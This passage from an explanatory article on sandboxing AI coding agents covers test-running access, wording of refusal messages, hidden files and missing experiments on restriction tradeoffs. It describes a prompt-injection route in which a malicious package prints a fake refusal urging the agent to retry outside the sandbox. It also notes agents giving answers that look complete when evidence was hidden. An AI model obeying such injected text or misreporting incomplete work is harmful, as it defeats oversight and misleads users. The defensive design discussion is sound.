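Agents that could run the tests solved 3.8 percentage points more tasks than agents that couldn't, based on 183 tasks from two Python projects with two runs per task in each setting. Under the benchmark's official scoring, this difference isn't statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.077). It was significant when the researchers scored the solutions in their own sandbox. The benefit is likely but not firmly established. Ana's policy already lets her agent read `node_modules` and run `npm test`, so the agent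 could get this benefit.

### What a refusal message should contain

"Permission denied" tells an agent that an action failed, but not whether another route is open. A more useful message names the rule, the permitted alternative and whether trying again can help. For Ana's shop, the messages might look like this:

| Refused action | Ordinary error | More useful message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installing a package | "Read-only file system" | "You can't install packages during this task. Finish what you can and name the package in your report." |
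| Committing the fix | "Read-only file system" | "`.git` is read-only. Leave the changes uncommitted; Ana will review and commit them." |
| Contacting an unlisted site | Error 403 | "This site is not on the allowlist, so retrying will not help. Packages are available from the company mirror." |

When the kernel blocks an action, it returns only an error code, so the harness has to work out which rule applied and add an explanation for the agent. The harness should keep this explanation separate from the command's output. Otherwise a malicious package could print a fake refusal with instructions to try again outside the sandbox.

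Agents also need to be told when files are hidden, because they may otherwise conclude that the files don't exist. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests a similar problem with 72 tasks such as compliance audits. The access limits work correctly, but the agent's answer can look complete even though the agent isn't allowed to read some of the important evidence. An agent that knows a folder is hidden can at least report the gap.

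The evidence for better error messages is indirect. Cursor gave no figures for the improvement it saw after naming the cause of each failure, and Davidovich and colleagues used only bare errors. The harness can also state the limits at the start. Yang and colleagues told one of their agents in its instructions that it had no network and couldn't run the tests, and listed commands that would work. They didn't test the same agent without those instructions.

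### Comparisons that are still missing

The most useful missing experiment would keep the tasks, model and budget fixed and tighten one limit at a time. Davidovich and colleagues come closest, but their strict level changes file access, network access and several remaining privileges together. Readers therefore can't compare how much a read-only home directory and a shorter list of allowed sites each reduce task completion. The strict level also leaves out two common limits, blocking the network completely and hiding private files.

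A second experiment would compare bare error messages with messages that state the rule that blocked the action and a permitted alternative, using the same restricted tasks. A third would give agents more time or a person to ask. Many of the added failures were timeouts, so a longer time limit might prevent some of them, at a higher cost.

Tests of whether restricted agents finish less work should also measure safety. Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of their limits, but not how many attacks or accidents the limits prevented. Caper's evaluation measured both and found less harm but fewer finished tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging such limits, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.
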